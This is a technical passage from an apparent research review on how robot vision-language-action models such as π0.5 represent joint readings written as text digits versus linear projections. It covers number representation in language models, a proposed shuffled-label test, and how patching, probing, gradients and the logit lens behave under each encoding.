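Models also differ in how much of a number they represent before writing it. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that Llama 3 represents all three digits of the answer to an addition problem just before writing it. Gemma and Mistral, which write one digit at a time, represent the first digit well, but a probe for the last digit was right less than 24% of the time.

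In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) traced this kind of difference to the output tokens. They trained small models on addition and varied the input and output tokens separately. Models that wrote the answer digit by digit represented only its next digit, even if they read whole numbers as single tokens.

Digit-based models may therefore still combine the digits of a number. The missing digits belong to an answer the model hasn't written yet, whereas all the digits of a robot's joint reading are already in the prompt. π0.5 reads its state digits but doesn't write them, so the closer comparison is how Mistral represents numbers it has read.

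### Evidence from Gemma

PaliGemma, the VLM inside π0.5, is built on Google's Gemma. The most direct evidence comes from Gemma 2 9B, a larger and later model that also splits numbers into digits. There seems to be no comparable study of PaliGemma, and its training on images could have changed how it represents numbers.

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. For example, when a model adds 347 and 231 to get 578, copying in the units neurons' activations from a run on 261 + 512 = 773 changes the answer to 573, replacing only the last digit. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended sum 51% of the time for the units, 33% for the tens and 69% for the hundreds. Gemma 2 9B also processed each digit position separately, so this division isn't limited to models with whole-number tokens.

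Gemma's number line also has breaks. In a second study, Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, added a fixed extra distance whenever two numbers had different numbers of digits:

d = |log n₁ − log n₂| + λ

where λ is 1 if the digit counts differ and 0 otherwise. In all six models, including Gemma 2 9B, this fitted better than the smooth formula at both 10 and 100. For Gemma, the extra term raised the average correlation with the measured distances by 0.28 at 100, compared with 0.02 at 150, where the number of digits doesn't change. Llama had a similar break at 100 although 99 and 100 are both single tokens there, so the written form of the number is enough to cause it.

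Cacioli's result suggests that a model may already have a gap in its number line between 99 and 100 before robot training. π0.5's prompt also gets longer when a number in it goes from 99 to 100.

But activations can be arranged in order without knowledge of numbers. Cacioli also gave the models invented words such as "glorp" and "blicket" and stated their order in the prompt. The activations followed that order, with a much weaker break. Štefánik and colleagues' wave probe also worked on days of the week and months. So a researcher who finds ordered state tokens in a robot model can't assume that the order came from arithmetic.

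PaliGemma can also write numbers using 1,024 extra tokens for positions in an image, each standing for one bin of a normalised coordinate (*PaliGemma*, 2024). Their embeddings started out random and got their meaning from training on visual tasks. π0.5 doesn't use these tokens for joint readings, even though binned coordinates are arguably closer to joint positions than prices or dates are.

### Years, prices and emergency numbers

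Numbers in text often mean something other than a quantity. In the web text that models are trained on, 911 is an emergency number, 747 is an aircraft, 1984 is a novel, and 99 is a common ending for prices. The words around numbers affect how models represent them. Fu and colleagues swapped numbers between documents, which kept typical number sequences but broke their link to the surrounding text. The score for reading the last digit fell from 85 to 29. It was 45 when each number could interact with words but not with other numbers.

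These experiments measured numerical structure, so they don't show that models associate particular numbers with unrelated ideas. But a model that learns about numbers from the words around them has probably also learned to associate the numbers with those words.

The tokenizer affects where a model can store such associations. A model with a single token for 911 can store the link to emergencies in that token's embedding. Gemma splits 911 into the tokens 9, 1 and 1, which also occur in many other numbers, so the link has to form in later layers, after the model has combined the digits.

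π0.5's bins also limit which associations can matter. Its state text contains nothing above 255, which excludes 911, 747 and every recent year. The example prompt for the UR5e does contain 112, the European emergency number. A more plausible source of confusion is 180, which in ordinary text often means half a turn. On the example joint, bin 180 means about 37°.

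## Does that knowledge still apply when a number stands for a joint position?

The case for writing joint readings as text is that the model can reuse what it has already learned about numbers. It rests on four claims:

- Number tokens carry order and size from language training.
- Joint readings written as text use the same embeddings as other numbers.
- Bins with similar numbers stand for similar physical positions.
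- The trained policy uses this ready-made structure instead of learning its own.

Studies of Llama, Mistral and Gemma support the claim about numerical order and size well. The other claims are about robots. π0.5 uses the same embeddings for joint readings and ordinary numbers. Within a single joint, similar numbers mean similar positions, with common exceptions. There is hardly any direct evidence about what trained policies use.

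### Do joint readings share their embeddings with other numbers?

In π0.5, the digits of the bin index 175 start from the same embeddings as they would in a price list. Driess and colleagues say the advantage of text is that, of their three forms of state, it is the closest to what the VLM "might have seen during pre-training". They also train on image captions and questions about images alongside robot data, so the digit embeddings must remain useful for ordinary text.

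Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, measured this kind of closeness for actions. They calculated the probability that Gemma 3 12B, a VLM, before any robot training, assigned to robot actions written in ordinary language and in arbitrary tokens. Ordinary language scored much higher, partly because they chose the tokens that the model rated least likely. A high probability also doesn't show that the model connects a number with a movement, since the row of numbers in π0.5's prompt could equally appear in a spreadsheet.

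Much of what a model has learned about numbers with several digits is in its later layers, which robot training also changes. When Hancock and colleagues tested the released π0.5 on standard sets of questions about images, it scored 5.1 out of 100 on charts and 4.6 on documents. This may mean that π0.5 has lost much of its number knowledge, or only that it can no longer phrase an answer. Shi and colleagues warn about confusing the two in their own study of robot models.

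Training on robot digits doesn't have to do such damage. VLM2VLA, a robot model that Hancock and colleagues built from Gemma, writes its actions in ordinary digits and scored 58.3 on the chart questions, compared with 55.1 for Gemma. But it is four times the size of π0.5, and its designers used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them.

### When similar numbers mean different positions

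Within one joint, the numbers match the positions well. A higher bin number always means a larger value, and equal steps between bins are equal steps in angle.

Bin numbers have no natural zero or unit, though. On the UR5e's base joint from the earlier example, bin 128 means an angle of about 0°, not 128°. Bins 100 and 200 stand for about −19° and 51°, so the second angle isn't twice the first. As with temperatures in Celsius, the differences between bin numbers are meaningful but their ratios aren't. This is a poor fit for language models, which place numbers on a roughly logarithmic scale, where the distance between two numbers depends on their ratio.

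Even the choice of which direction is positive is arbitrary. If the manufacturer had defined the opposite rotation as positive, bin 5 would be bin 250 and bin 15 would be bin 240. The same 7° turn would cover 1/27 of the distance on a logarithmic scale.

What a number means also depends on its place in the prompt and on the dataset. The ranges below are invented:

| Where the number 200 appears | What it means |
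|---|---|
| Base joint, range −90° to 90° in training | About 51° |
| The same joint in a dataset with range −45° to 90° | About 61° |
| A joint with range −20° to 20° | About 11° |
| Gripper, from closed to open | About 78% open |

The prompt doesn't include these ranges, so the model has to infer them from the images, the other numbers or patterns in each dataset. Driess and colleagues trained one model on 12 robot configurations, which makes the ranges harder to infer. Fine-tuning can also change the bin number assigned to an angle. For example, 33.3° is bin 175 with the first range in the table and bin 148 with the second. A researcher who gives two checkpoints the same digits may therefore be comparing their responses to different poses.

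Comparing neighbouring numbers in the prompt is usually pointless too. If the base is at 175 and the shoulder is at 112, the model can't tell from those numbers whether the base has turned further than the shoulder. In ordinary text, numbers that appear together are often comparable, and models learn from this. When Fu and colleagues allowed eight numbers in each training sequence instead of one, the score for reading a number's last digit rose from 45 to 77.

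Joints that turn all the way round cause a different problem. If the range is −180° to 180°, a turn from 179.5° to −179.5° can be a movement of one degree, but the number goes from 255 to 0. If the joint has a mechanical stop at that point, the motor has to go almost a full turn the other way, so the large change in the number matches the motor's movement. It still doesn't match the change in the hand's orientation, which is small.

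Quaternions, the four-number descriptions of a rotation, have an even odder property. Changing the sign of all four numbers gives the same rotation. With each component on a range from −1 to 1, a quarter turn about the vertical axis can be either of these:

`128 128 218 218`
`128 128 37 37`

Software can prevent this by always choosing the version with a positive last component, but that creates a jump elsewhere. As the rotation goes from 179° to 181°, the text changes from `128 128 255 129` to `128 128 0 129`. The state that Wang and colleagues used on their UR3 arm contains a quaternion and six joint angles, so a sign change in the quaternion could alter up to four of the 16 tokens while the arm stood still.

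A linear projection receives the same normalised values as text, so it also puts 179.5° and −179.5° far apart and gives different embeddings to the two quaternions that represent the same rotation. Engineers can fix the wraparound for either encoding by supplying the sine and cosine of the angle. Text has an additional problem because the model has already learned relationships between numbers from language training, such as ratios and shared digits, that may have nothing to do with the arm.

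### Frozen language models that read states

Language models can make use of robot states without robot training. *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues, 2023) tested this with pretrained models, mostly from the GPT-3 family. The researchers kept the weights fixed, so the models could rely only on their pretraining and the examples in the prompt.

In one test, a person guided a robot's hand through a sweeping motion for 20 to 30 seconds. The researchers recorded the hand's position and orientation (as a quaternion) about three times a second and wrote each value as an integer from 0 to 100. When given the first two-thirds of the sequence and asked to continue it, larger models generally did better. In another test, models balanced a simulated pole on a cart. The prompt contained earlier attempts, with the pole's angle and velocity written as numbers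 from 0 to 100. Performance improved on average over 100 attempts.

Mirchandani and colleagues also replaced the digits in some abstract puzzles with random tokens from the vocabulary. On one set of 800 puzzles, the best model went from solving 85 to solving an average of 44. On a second set, which involved rearranging sequences, accuracy fell from 75% to 58%. So the models could follow many patterns without familiar symbols, but did much better with them.

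This loss probably has little to do with numerical size. In the first set of puzzles, the digits are just names for colours, so it doesn't matter that 8 is larger than 6. Unfamiliar tokens alone seem to make a task harder, and any test that replaces digits with other tokens has to allow for this.

A number's size should matter more in a task where the models continued a wave that kept growing. They had to produce values higher than any in the prompt, which requires some knowledge of numerical order. Mirchandani and colleagues point out that number tokens help here because the model has already learned something about their scale. Replacing the numbers with random tokens would have tested this directly, but they report that test for the puzzles, not for waves or robot states.

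More recently, *TalkWithMachines* (2024) prompted a language model for movements of the robot's hand along named axes, where 1 means one millimetre. VLM2VLA uses commands such as "move forward by 4.2 centimeters". These numbers have real units, so what a model learned about length from ordinary text is more likely to apply. Both examples are commands, but one could write joint states the same way, for example as "base 33 degrees". The same angle would then have the same text in every dataset, but it would use more tokens.

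### Do trained policies use what language training taught?

In the comparison by Driess and colleagues, dedicated tokens with random embeddings did worse than text, but a continuous projection without any number knowledge did as well as text. This suggests that similar values need similar embeddings from the start, whether or not the similarity comes from language. But the projection might have done well for another reason, such as preserving exact values, while text benefited from number knowledge. Distinguishing these explanations would require an encoding that keeps the familiar digits but removes the order of the bins.

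Designers can also give tokens an order without using numbers. *OpenVLA* reassigns rarely used vocabulary entries to action bins. *MolmoAct* (2025), which presents a later robot model, criticises this because the bins have an order but the tokens are "effectively unrelated". It instead gives neighbouring bins neighbouring symbols made of similar characters, which it describes as a better starting point for training. The state tokens of Wang and colleagues also follow the order of the bins without being digits. Their policy performed well, but it performed almost as well without state, so this is weak evidence that number knowledge is unnecessary.

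Hancock and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. They trained a second version of VLM2VLA in the same way and on the same data, but replaced the ten digits in the actions with Gemma's ten least likely tokens. This version was competitive on simple tasks. When the robot had to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character, it succeeded in 30% of attempts, compared with 60% for the version with digits. With 30 attempts each, a gap this large is unlikely to be pure chance, although this was one of five tasks.

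The lost number knowledge probably didn't cause the gap. The version without digits also struggled with instructions in other languages and had trouble identifying the right object in its written plans, which it produces before any action numbers. Hancock and colleagues suspect a disconnect between the VLM's knowledge of the world and the new action tokens. The tokens' unfamiliarity may also have contributed, as in the puzzles. The experiment also concerns only numbers that the model writes, since VLM2VLA receives no joint readings.

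Knowledge of numbers can speed up later training if the new task needs it. Fu and colleagues trained one model on ordinary text and another on text with every number replaced by a random one. When they fine-tuned both to add six- and nine-digit numbers, the one trained on ordinary text learned markedly faster. Addition depends on digit values in a way that moving an arm doesn't, so the benefit for a robot could be much smaller.

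### Does robot training overwrite the meaning of numbers?

Shi and colleagues found that robot training changes π0.5's representations of text more than its representations of images. They compared the original VLM, the model after general robot training, and the model after fine-tuning on LIBERO. In OpenVLA, the representations of text changed less than those of images and of the combined input.

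Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how two networks arrange the same inputs. For each input, they averaged the activations of all the text tokens in one layer. With N inputs, this gives a table X with N rows for one checkpoint and a table Y for another. After subtracting the mean from each column, they computed

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. If each table had a single column, this would be the squared correlation between them. A value of 1 means that both checkpoints arrange the inputs in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale, and lower values mean that training has rearranged them. Shi and colleagues averaged the result over layers and did the same for image tokens and for all tokens together.

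The text in this measurement contained no joint readings, only "A photo of a robot" followed by the task instruction, so the result doesn't show whether π0.5's number tokens lose their original meaning. In π0.5, text tokens also attend to the images, so part of the change could come from visual information reaching the text positions. Shi and colleagues also note that they had no random baseline, which makes it hard to judge how large a given change is.

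Adding numbers to the prompts wouldn't be enough, because CKA can miss small but important components. In the earlier example, a number's size moves the activations ten times as much as its last digit. If the two vary independently, and robot training preserved the size component but completely scrambled the last digit, CKA would still be 0.9999. A large change in other components could also produce a low CKA value while every digit remained intact.

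A better version would give PaliGemma and π0.5 the same 256 prompts, which would differ only in one joint's number, and compare the activations at the digits instead of averaging over the text. It would also have to examine the number's size and its digits separately.

### The shuffled-label test

To find out whether policies use pretrained number knowledge, researchers could keep the digits in the prompt and change what they stand for. There seems to be no published test of this kind for robot state. It would train several copies of the same VLM on the same demonstrations, with different labels for the bins:

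| Version | Labels for bins 174, 175 and 176 | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 174, 175, 176 | Nothing |
| Reversed | 81, 80, 79 | Larger numbers mean smaller values |
| Swapped digits | 235, 231, 238 | Every digit stands for a different one, by a fixed rule |
| New symbols | Three unused tokens for each bin | The digits are unfamiliar but keep their places |
| Shuffled bins | 31, 208, 94 | Neighbouring bins have unrelated numbers |

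Every version gives each bin its own label, so no information is lost. Even with shuffled bins, a model could memorise which position each of the 256 numbers stands for.

The policy with shuffled bins might learn more slowly even if number knowledge doesn't help. Ordinary labels are easier even for a network that has never processed language, because neighbouring bins such as 174, 175 and 176 share their first two digits. Isolating the effect of number knowledge would require repeating the comparison with a randomly initialised network and checking whether shuffling slows the pretrained network more.

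Swapping the digits is a cleaner test because the ordinary and swapped versions use the same ten tokens, number lengths and place values. The two versions are equivalent for a network whose digit embeddings start out random, since its initial embeddings for 1 and 2 don't differ systematically. If the training data contain no ordinary text, a consistent difference between the versions must therefore come from pretraining. If a pretrained model learned the swapped version even more slowly than the one with new symbols, the digits' old meanings would be interfering with learning.

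The test should start from a VLM with no robot training, because a π0.5 checkpoint has already learned the ordinary labels. It should use a task where the cameras can't show everything the policy needs to know about the arm. Many policies do nearly as well without state, and on a task where that happens, all five versions could reach the same success rate. The researchers should also measure prediction error throughout training, since pretrained knowledge might give a policy a head start that disappears by the end. Several training runs per version would show how much of any difference is noise.

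For interpretability, the most useful result would be how the activations are arranged in the version with shuffled bins. With ordinary labels, the numbers and the joint positions have the same order, so a researcher who finds the activations in that order can't tell whether it came from language training or robot training. Shuffling makes the two orders differ, so if the activations follow the written numbers, their order comes from language training, and if they follow the joint positions, it comes from robot training. Both orders could appear in the same model, perhaps with the written order in early layers and the physical order in layers closer to the action output.

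## How well can joint values be probed, edited and traced under each encoding?

The standard tools for finding out how a policy uses its joint readings work with both text numbers and projected states, but they fail in different ways on each. The simplest is to alter one reading in the input and see how the actions change.

### Changing one joint

In the UR5e prompt, a researcher can change the base joint's 175 to 176 while holding fixed the images, the instruction, the other six numbers and the random noise that the policy turns into actions. The new prompt still follows the training format. One bin on this joint is 0.7°, so the camera images fit the new number about as well as the old one.

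Repeating this for all 256 bins gives a curve of the action against the joint value. If the curve jumps between 199 and 200, where all three digits change, and is smooth on either side, the policy is probably responding to the digits as well as to the size of the number. A policy with projected state is a good control, since its input has no digit boundaries.

Text edits can't be smaller than one bin, and raising a reading that is already at 255 does nothing.

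With a linear projection, a researcher can change joint j by any amount δ by adding δwⱼ to the embedding, where wⱼ is that joint's column of W. Only rounding limits how small δ can be. In bfloat16, neighbouring values just above 1 are 1/128 apart, so a change of 0.001 to an entry of that size mostly disappears in rounding. Running the model in 32-bit precision avoids this.

Because a projection doesn't clip its input, nothing warns the researcher when an edited value is far outside the training data.

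With either encoding, a large edit to the joint state makes it disagree with the camera images. If a researcher changes the base joint angle by 70° but leaves the images the same, the test shows how the policy handles that conflict, which may differ from how it responds to an arm that has actually turned. In a simulator, the researcher can avoid this conflict by also rendering the arm in the new pose. Quaternions need extra care, because after a change to just one of the four numbers, they no longer describe a rotation.

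### Tracing an action back to a joint

Text gives each joint its own positions in the sequence, so a researcher can add up the attention from the action tokens to the elbow's digits and compare it with the total for the wrist's. A joint at 175 may receive more attention than a joint at 6 just because it has three digit tokens instead of one. After the first layer, each digit's position also contains information from the images and the other joints, so attention to the elbow's digits in layer 10 may reflect that information rather than the elbow's state.

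A projected state occupies a single token position. When an action token attends to it with weight 0.3, that weight applies to the whole vector, which encodes all the joints. Attention weights therefore can't separate the elbow's contribution from the wrist's.

Gradients can. Let a be one number in the predicted action, such as the gripper's next position. Its sensitivity to joint j is

∂a/∂qⱼ = wⱼ · ∂a/∂h

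where ∂a/∂h lists how much a changes with each entry of the state embedding h. One backward pass through the network computes this list, and multiplying it by the columns of W then gives the sensitivity to every joint. The result is in normalised units. For the example base joint, dividing by 90 converts it to a change per degree.

In π0, the gradient has to pass through all ten steps of action generation. A two-layer projection has no fixed column for each joint, so the gradient should be taken directly with respect to the joint values q.

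This doesn't work for digits. Sorting a value into a bin has a slope of zero inside the bin and a jump at its edge. The embedding of the digit 5 does have a gradient, but it describes tiny changes to a vector, and the nearest valid input is the embedding of a different digit, which may be far away. The alternative is a finite difference, which compares two complete runs with the bin index b raised and lowered by one:

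∂a/∂x ≈ 64 × [a(b + 1) − a(b − 1)]

For the base joint at 175, the policy is run with 174 and with 176. These values are two bins apart, or 1/64 of a normalised unit, so the difference in output is multiplied by 64 to give the change per unit. Seven joints take 14 runs. Near a boundary such as 200, where the first digit changes, a step of five bins in each direction (with a factor of 12.8) makes the result depend less on the notation.

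Finite differences are also a useful check on gradients for projected states. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared activation patching with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching with less computation. They changed the instruction, for example from "left" to "right", and measured the effect of each layer in the part of the model that generates actions. The correlation between estimated and real effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5, which is indistinguishable from zero. At several π0.5 layers, the estimated effect of changing a direction word was close to zero or slightly positive when the real effect was strongly negative.

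Wulff and Cangelosi didn't change the joint readings. Gradients may work better for joints than for words, because they are more accurate for small changes, and turning a joint by one degree is a much smaller change than swapping a word. Still, a gradient can miss thresholds. If a policy lifts its arm once the gripper reading falls below some value, the gradient may be almost zero on both sides of that value even though the reading determines what the arm does.

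### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching needs matching positions in the two runs, and a number that gains or loses a digit shifts everything after it. Here are the tokens after "State:" in two prompts in which the base is at 100 or 99 and the shoulder is at 112:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base at 100 | space | 1 | 0 | 0 | space | 1 | 1 | 2 |
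| Base at 99 | space | 9 | 9 | space | 1 | 1 | 2 | space |

Copying position 5 from the upper run into the lower one replaces the shoulder's first digit with a separator, although the shoulder hasn't moved. The actions may well change, and a researcher could easily mistake the change for an effect of the base joint.

Pairs of recorded states with matching digit counts can be hard to find. If all 256 bins were equally common, two readings of one joint would have the same number of digits about half the time. If the seven joints were also independent, all the counts would match in only 0.7% of pairs. Real readings aren't uniform or independent, but the digit counts in random pairs will still often differ.

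Comparing two versions of a prompt that differ in one joint value is easier when both values have the same number of digits, as they do within 10 to 99 or 100 to 255. Comparing 99 with 100 requires matching tokens by role, such as the units digit of the shoulder value in each prompt. Writing 99 as 099 would keep the length constant, but a released π0.5 checkpoint has never received leading zeros in its state. Engineers who train their own model could use them from the start.

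A projected state always takes one position, so the runs stay aligned, but copying the activations at that position transfers every joint at once. A researcher can isolate the elbow by copying activations from a second run that differs only in the elbow's value. Any effect then comes from the elbow, even in later layers where its column of W no longer gives the right direction. The same approach works for text.

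Patching only the state's own positions can also miss information that has already moved to other tokens. By layer 10, the VLM's image and word tokens may hold enough joint information for the policy to act on, so patching the digits or the projected token may have little effect. A weak result at layer 10 therefore doesn't mean that the policy ignores the joint. In π0, the image and word tokens never attend to the state, so there are fewer positions to check.

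When two runs had different lengths, Grant and colleagues avoided the alignment problem by overwriting only the 50 action positions and leaving the image and prompt tokens unchanged. This works with either encoding, but the action positions combine everything the policy has received. On a real UR10e arm, they replayed recorded activations after moving the object 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 attempts, the arm went to the recorded position. The activations therefore contained information about that position, but overwriting them all at once can't show whether joint readings or camera images supplied it.

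### Switching the state off

Removing the state seems like an easy way to measure its effect, but every replacement is itself an input:

| Replacement | What the policy receives | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Zero embedding | A vector that probably matches no pose | The policy may react to the unfamiliar vector |
| 128 for every number | The middle of every joint's range | The policy may respond as if the arm were in that pose |
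| Digits hidden from attention | A prompt with a gap in it | The policy never saw this format in training |
| A reading from another moment | A pose the robot has really taken | The result depends on which pose the researcher picks |

A zero embedding can affect other tokens even in the first layer. In Gemma's attention, a token whose vector is all zeros gets a score of zero. Because scores can be negative, this token can still take attention away from other tokens, though it passes on no information of its own.

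For a state with quaternions, the string of 128s may not describe a pose. If each component runs from −1 to 1, four 128s stand for four values near zero, which no rotation has. In a linear projection, the bias b on its own represents the same middle values. A fair comparison of encodings would use the same replacement pose in both, and preferably average the results over many real poses.

Zhao and colleagues used several of these methods on their 180 matched inputs, four moments from expert demonstrations of each of the 45 kitchen tasks. When they zeroed the embeddings of projected states, they kept the tokens' positions and attention masks. For text, they used both a string that encodes a zero state and a version with the digits masked. Using both is sensible because an effect that appears with each is less likely to come from the replacement itself.

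With one projected state in the VLM, 17.3% of the words' attention to images moved to different patches. This figure is the average over the last six layers of

D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − pᵢ′|

where pᵢ is the share of image attention that goes to patch i with the state present, and pᵢ′ is the share without it. With eight states, the average was 22.0%. The shares cover image patches only, so attention to the state token itself doesn't count. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare this with swapping one real pose for another, which would show how much of the shift came from the zero vector.

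When a single state entered the VLM, the change it made to the action had a cosine similarity of 0.245 with the change needed. On the same inputs, the similarity was 0.079 when the state entered the action expert. Both policies used projections, so these figures compare entry points, not encodings. The text version's results appear only as curves, without final values.

The cosine c and the relative size of the change, m, together give the remaining distance to the expert action. It is

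√(1 − 2mc + m²)

times the original distance. With the average values for the VLM version (m = 0.297), this is 0.97, so state brings the action only about 3% closer to the expert's. For the action-expert version (m = 0.174), the distance stays the same. These improvements are smaller than the 7% and 1% estimated earlier because they also count the part of the change that pushes the action sideways. Using averages makes the calculation rough, and an expert's action is only one of several that might work.

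For policies that take a history of states, Zhao and colleagues removed information less disruptively by replacing eight successive states with eight copies of the current one, so every token remained a valid state embedding. On the toast-preparation task, this changed the predicted action by 0.198 in the middle of a stage and by 1.033 at the boundary between stages. The policy therefore seems to use recent movement most when selecting the next stage. But eight identical states also describe an arm that has stopped, so some of the change may be a response to that.

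### What a successful probe shows

A probe that recovers the elbow angle from a state token proves very little, because the angle was part of the model's input. High accuracy in the early layers confirms only that the input reached them. With a linear projection, a linear probe on the input embedding can recover every joint value exactly. With text, a probe that receives a number's digits in separate slots can recover the number by multiplying each digit by its place value and adding the results.

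A successful probe elsewhere in the network also doesn't show that the information came from the state. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on each layer of π0.5 and OpenVLA to predict the hand's position and orientation, the gripper opening, and the robot's next movement. They conclude that states and actions are linearly readable in both models. But OpenVLA receives no joint readings, so its probes must have relied mainly on information from the camera images. A probe on π0.5 could also rely on the images, even if the prompt contained the state.

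The results don't allow a clean comparison of the two models because Buurmeijer and colleagues tested π0.5 on LIBERO simulations and OpenVLA on BridgeData V2, a collection of real robot recordings. In their conference abstract, they describe action-related features as "poorly linearly separable" in OpenVLA but accurately recoverable in π0.5. This doesn't contradict the finding about state, since a model can represent where the hand is without representing its next movement as clearly.

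A few controls make probing more informative:

| Control | With text numbers | With a projection |
|---|---|---|
| Probe the raw input | Use the digits, lined up by joint and place | Use the state vector q |
| Hold out a range | Train the probe on bins below 200 and test it from 200 up | Use the same range of joint values |
| Change the state but not the images | Edit one number | Edit one entry of q |

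Testing a probe on a held-out range of joint values matters more for text than for projections. If a probe reads digits separately and was trained only on bins below 200, its training data contained no 2 in the hundreds place, so it should fail at 200 and above. A probe that reads the number's overall size has a better chance of working there. With a projection, a linear probe on the input should extend to the new range, so a probe failure at a later layer would suggest that the network's processing caused it. The training and test data should also come from different episodes, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

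It also helps to probe for a quantity that the input doesn't contain directly, such as the height of the hand, which depends on the joint angles through sines and cosines. If a probe on a layer's activations predicts the height much better than a linear probe on the joint angles does, the network has either calculated it from the angles or inferred it from the images.

Many studies average the activations over all tokens before probing. *Progress Probes P^2* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) did this with π0.5 to predict how far the robot had got with its task. When joint states are written as text, averaging in the input layer loses the order of the tokens, so 125 and 215 have the same average, and swapping the readings of two joints doesn't change it. If a probe on averaged activations from a later layer separates those states, the network has combined the digits or the probe is using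 information from the images. A projected state doesn't lose its order in this way, although averaging mixes it with hundreds of image tokens.

Bhardwaj and colleagues' probe explained 83% of the variation in progress on successful runs, compared with 69% for a probe on PaliGemma without robot training, so robot training seems to make progress easier to decode. But a robot's pose often shows how far along it is, and they report no probe trained on the raw joint readings, so it is unclear how much the policy's activations add beyond those readings.

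Yang and Mokalla, in *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared their probes of π0.5's action expert with probes trained on random labels. Signals from the movement-direction probes predicted failure best, and the meaningful labels were important to this result. Signals from the gripper-state probes were weaker. Comparison with random labels is a good check on whether a probe detects anything meaningful, but it can't show whether a gripper reading came from the state input or the cameras.

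### Does the reading follow the joint?

The most convincing control is to change one quantity and see whether the probe's prediction changes with it. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts*, did this for a drawer and a faucet in simulation. They moved the object through six positions while keeping the arm in the same pose, repeated this for four arm poses, and calculated a gain:

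gain = change in the probe's prediction / real change

On ordinary recordings, the probes for SmolVLA and OpenVLA predicted the drawer's position with an average error of 4 to 6 mm over a range of 160 mm. In the controlled test, the drawer moved while the arm stayed still. A perfect probe would have a gain of 1, but their gains were only 0.18 and 0.15, so when the drawer moved 100 mm, the predictions changed by less than 20 mm on average. For the faucet, the gains were 0.02 and 0.05.

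The likely reason is that the arm and the drawer move together in ordinary recordings. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues predicted the drawer's position from only the time and the robot's configuration, with an error of 1.5 mm. A probe could therefore do very well by reading the arm's pose and learning where the drawer usually is at that point.

The models may still represent the drawer despite the low gains. Kim and colleagues can't rule out that the gains were low because an open drawer with the arm in an unusual place was unlike anything in the training data. Training the probes on 36 controlled images instead of 36 ordinary ones improved their gains, so the low gains were partly due to what the probes had learned to use. The full pattern also didn't appear for a mug that could move freely, because the probe was already inaccurate on ordinary recordings.

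Kim and colleagues didn't probe joint readings, but their test is easy to adapt. Suppose a probe on the image tokens predicts that the base joint is at 0.37. The researcher changes the state to 0.57, keeps the images the same, and calculates the gain. A gain near 1 means the probe is reading information from the state input, and a gain near 0 means it is reading the pose from the images. For text, the edit changes 175 to 200, which keeps the number of digits the same. The test works equally well with a projection, so researchers could use it to directly compare how far joint information spreads under each encoding.

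### Editing along a probe's direction

A probe also gives a direction for editing activations. Suppose a probe reads the value z = w · x + b from an activation x, and the researcher wants z to be at most z_max. Buurmeijer and colleagues use the smallest change that achieves this:

u = (z_max − z) w / ‖w‖²

Adding u brings the probe's reading to exactly z_max. If the reading is already within the limit, the activation is unchanged. When applied to π0.5 during ten simulated tasks, these edits kept the gripper open or closed almost perfectly, with a success rate above 90%. They also controlled the height of the hand, though the success rate fell modestly, and slowed the arm more reliably than they sped it up.

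These experiments show that the directions affect what the robot does. But the aim was to control movements, not to change the state the policy received, so the results don't show that the policy represents its measured joint angles along those directions.

The smallest edit can also change more than one joint. In the earlier example, the projection's columns for the shoulder and elbow are equally long and 60° apart. A probe that reads the shoulder correctly has to ignore the elbow, so its direction points partly away from the elbow's column. The smallest edit that raises the shoulder reading by 0.2 therefore lowers the elbow reading by 0.1. Adding 0.2 times the shoulder's own column raises the shoulder by the same amount and leaves the elbow unchanged. With text numbers, a researcher can also change one joint alone by editing the prompt. In later layers, there is no known column to use under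 either encoding, so it is safer to compare two runs that differ in one joint and use the difference between their activations.

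## Can state tokens be interpreted through the model's vocabulary?

Several interpretability methods describe an activation by finding the words or numbers it most resembles. These methods return a result for every state token. When the state is written as text numbers, the result is often a plausible digit, but π0.5's training gives that digit no particular meaning. For a projected state, the result can be a word unrelated to the arm.

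### What the logit lens returns

The best known of these methods is the logit lens. To choose its next word, a language model multiplies its final activation by a vocabulary matrix, which gives every token a score called a logit. The logit lens applies the same step to an activation h from an earlier layer:

logits = U · norm(h)

U has one row per vocabulary entry, and norm is the model's final rescaling of the vector. For ordinary text, the highest-scoring tokens show how the model's prediction of the next word develops from layer to layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* lists the lens among the key techniques for VLMs.

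Gemma, the language model inside PaliGemma, uses its embedding table as U. If a researcher applies the lens to the embedding of the digit 7 before any layer has processed it, the top token is almost certain to be 7. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes, so the layers must outweigh or cancel the digit's embedding before a different token ranks first.

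PaliGemma has no token for 175, so the lens can only return one digit at a time. Two simple patterns are possible:

| Token in the prompt | space | 1 | 7 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading if the lens shows the input | space | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Reading if the lens shows the next token | 1 | 7 | 5 | space |

Neither pattern shows that the model has combined the digits into the value 175. If the model stores the number's size along a direction unrelated to any digit's embedding, the lens won't show it.

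### Does training give the reading a meaning?

The lens works on text because a language model learns to predict the next token at every position. PaliGemma doesn't learn to do this for its prompts, because its training loss covers only the answer. Robot training with openpi doesn't teach it either, because the loss covers only the actions. Physical Intelligence's internal training code could include a next-token loss on the prompt, but this would teach the model little, because each prompt token can attend to the next one and copy it.

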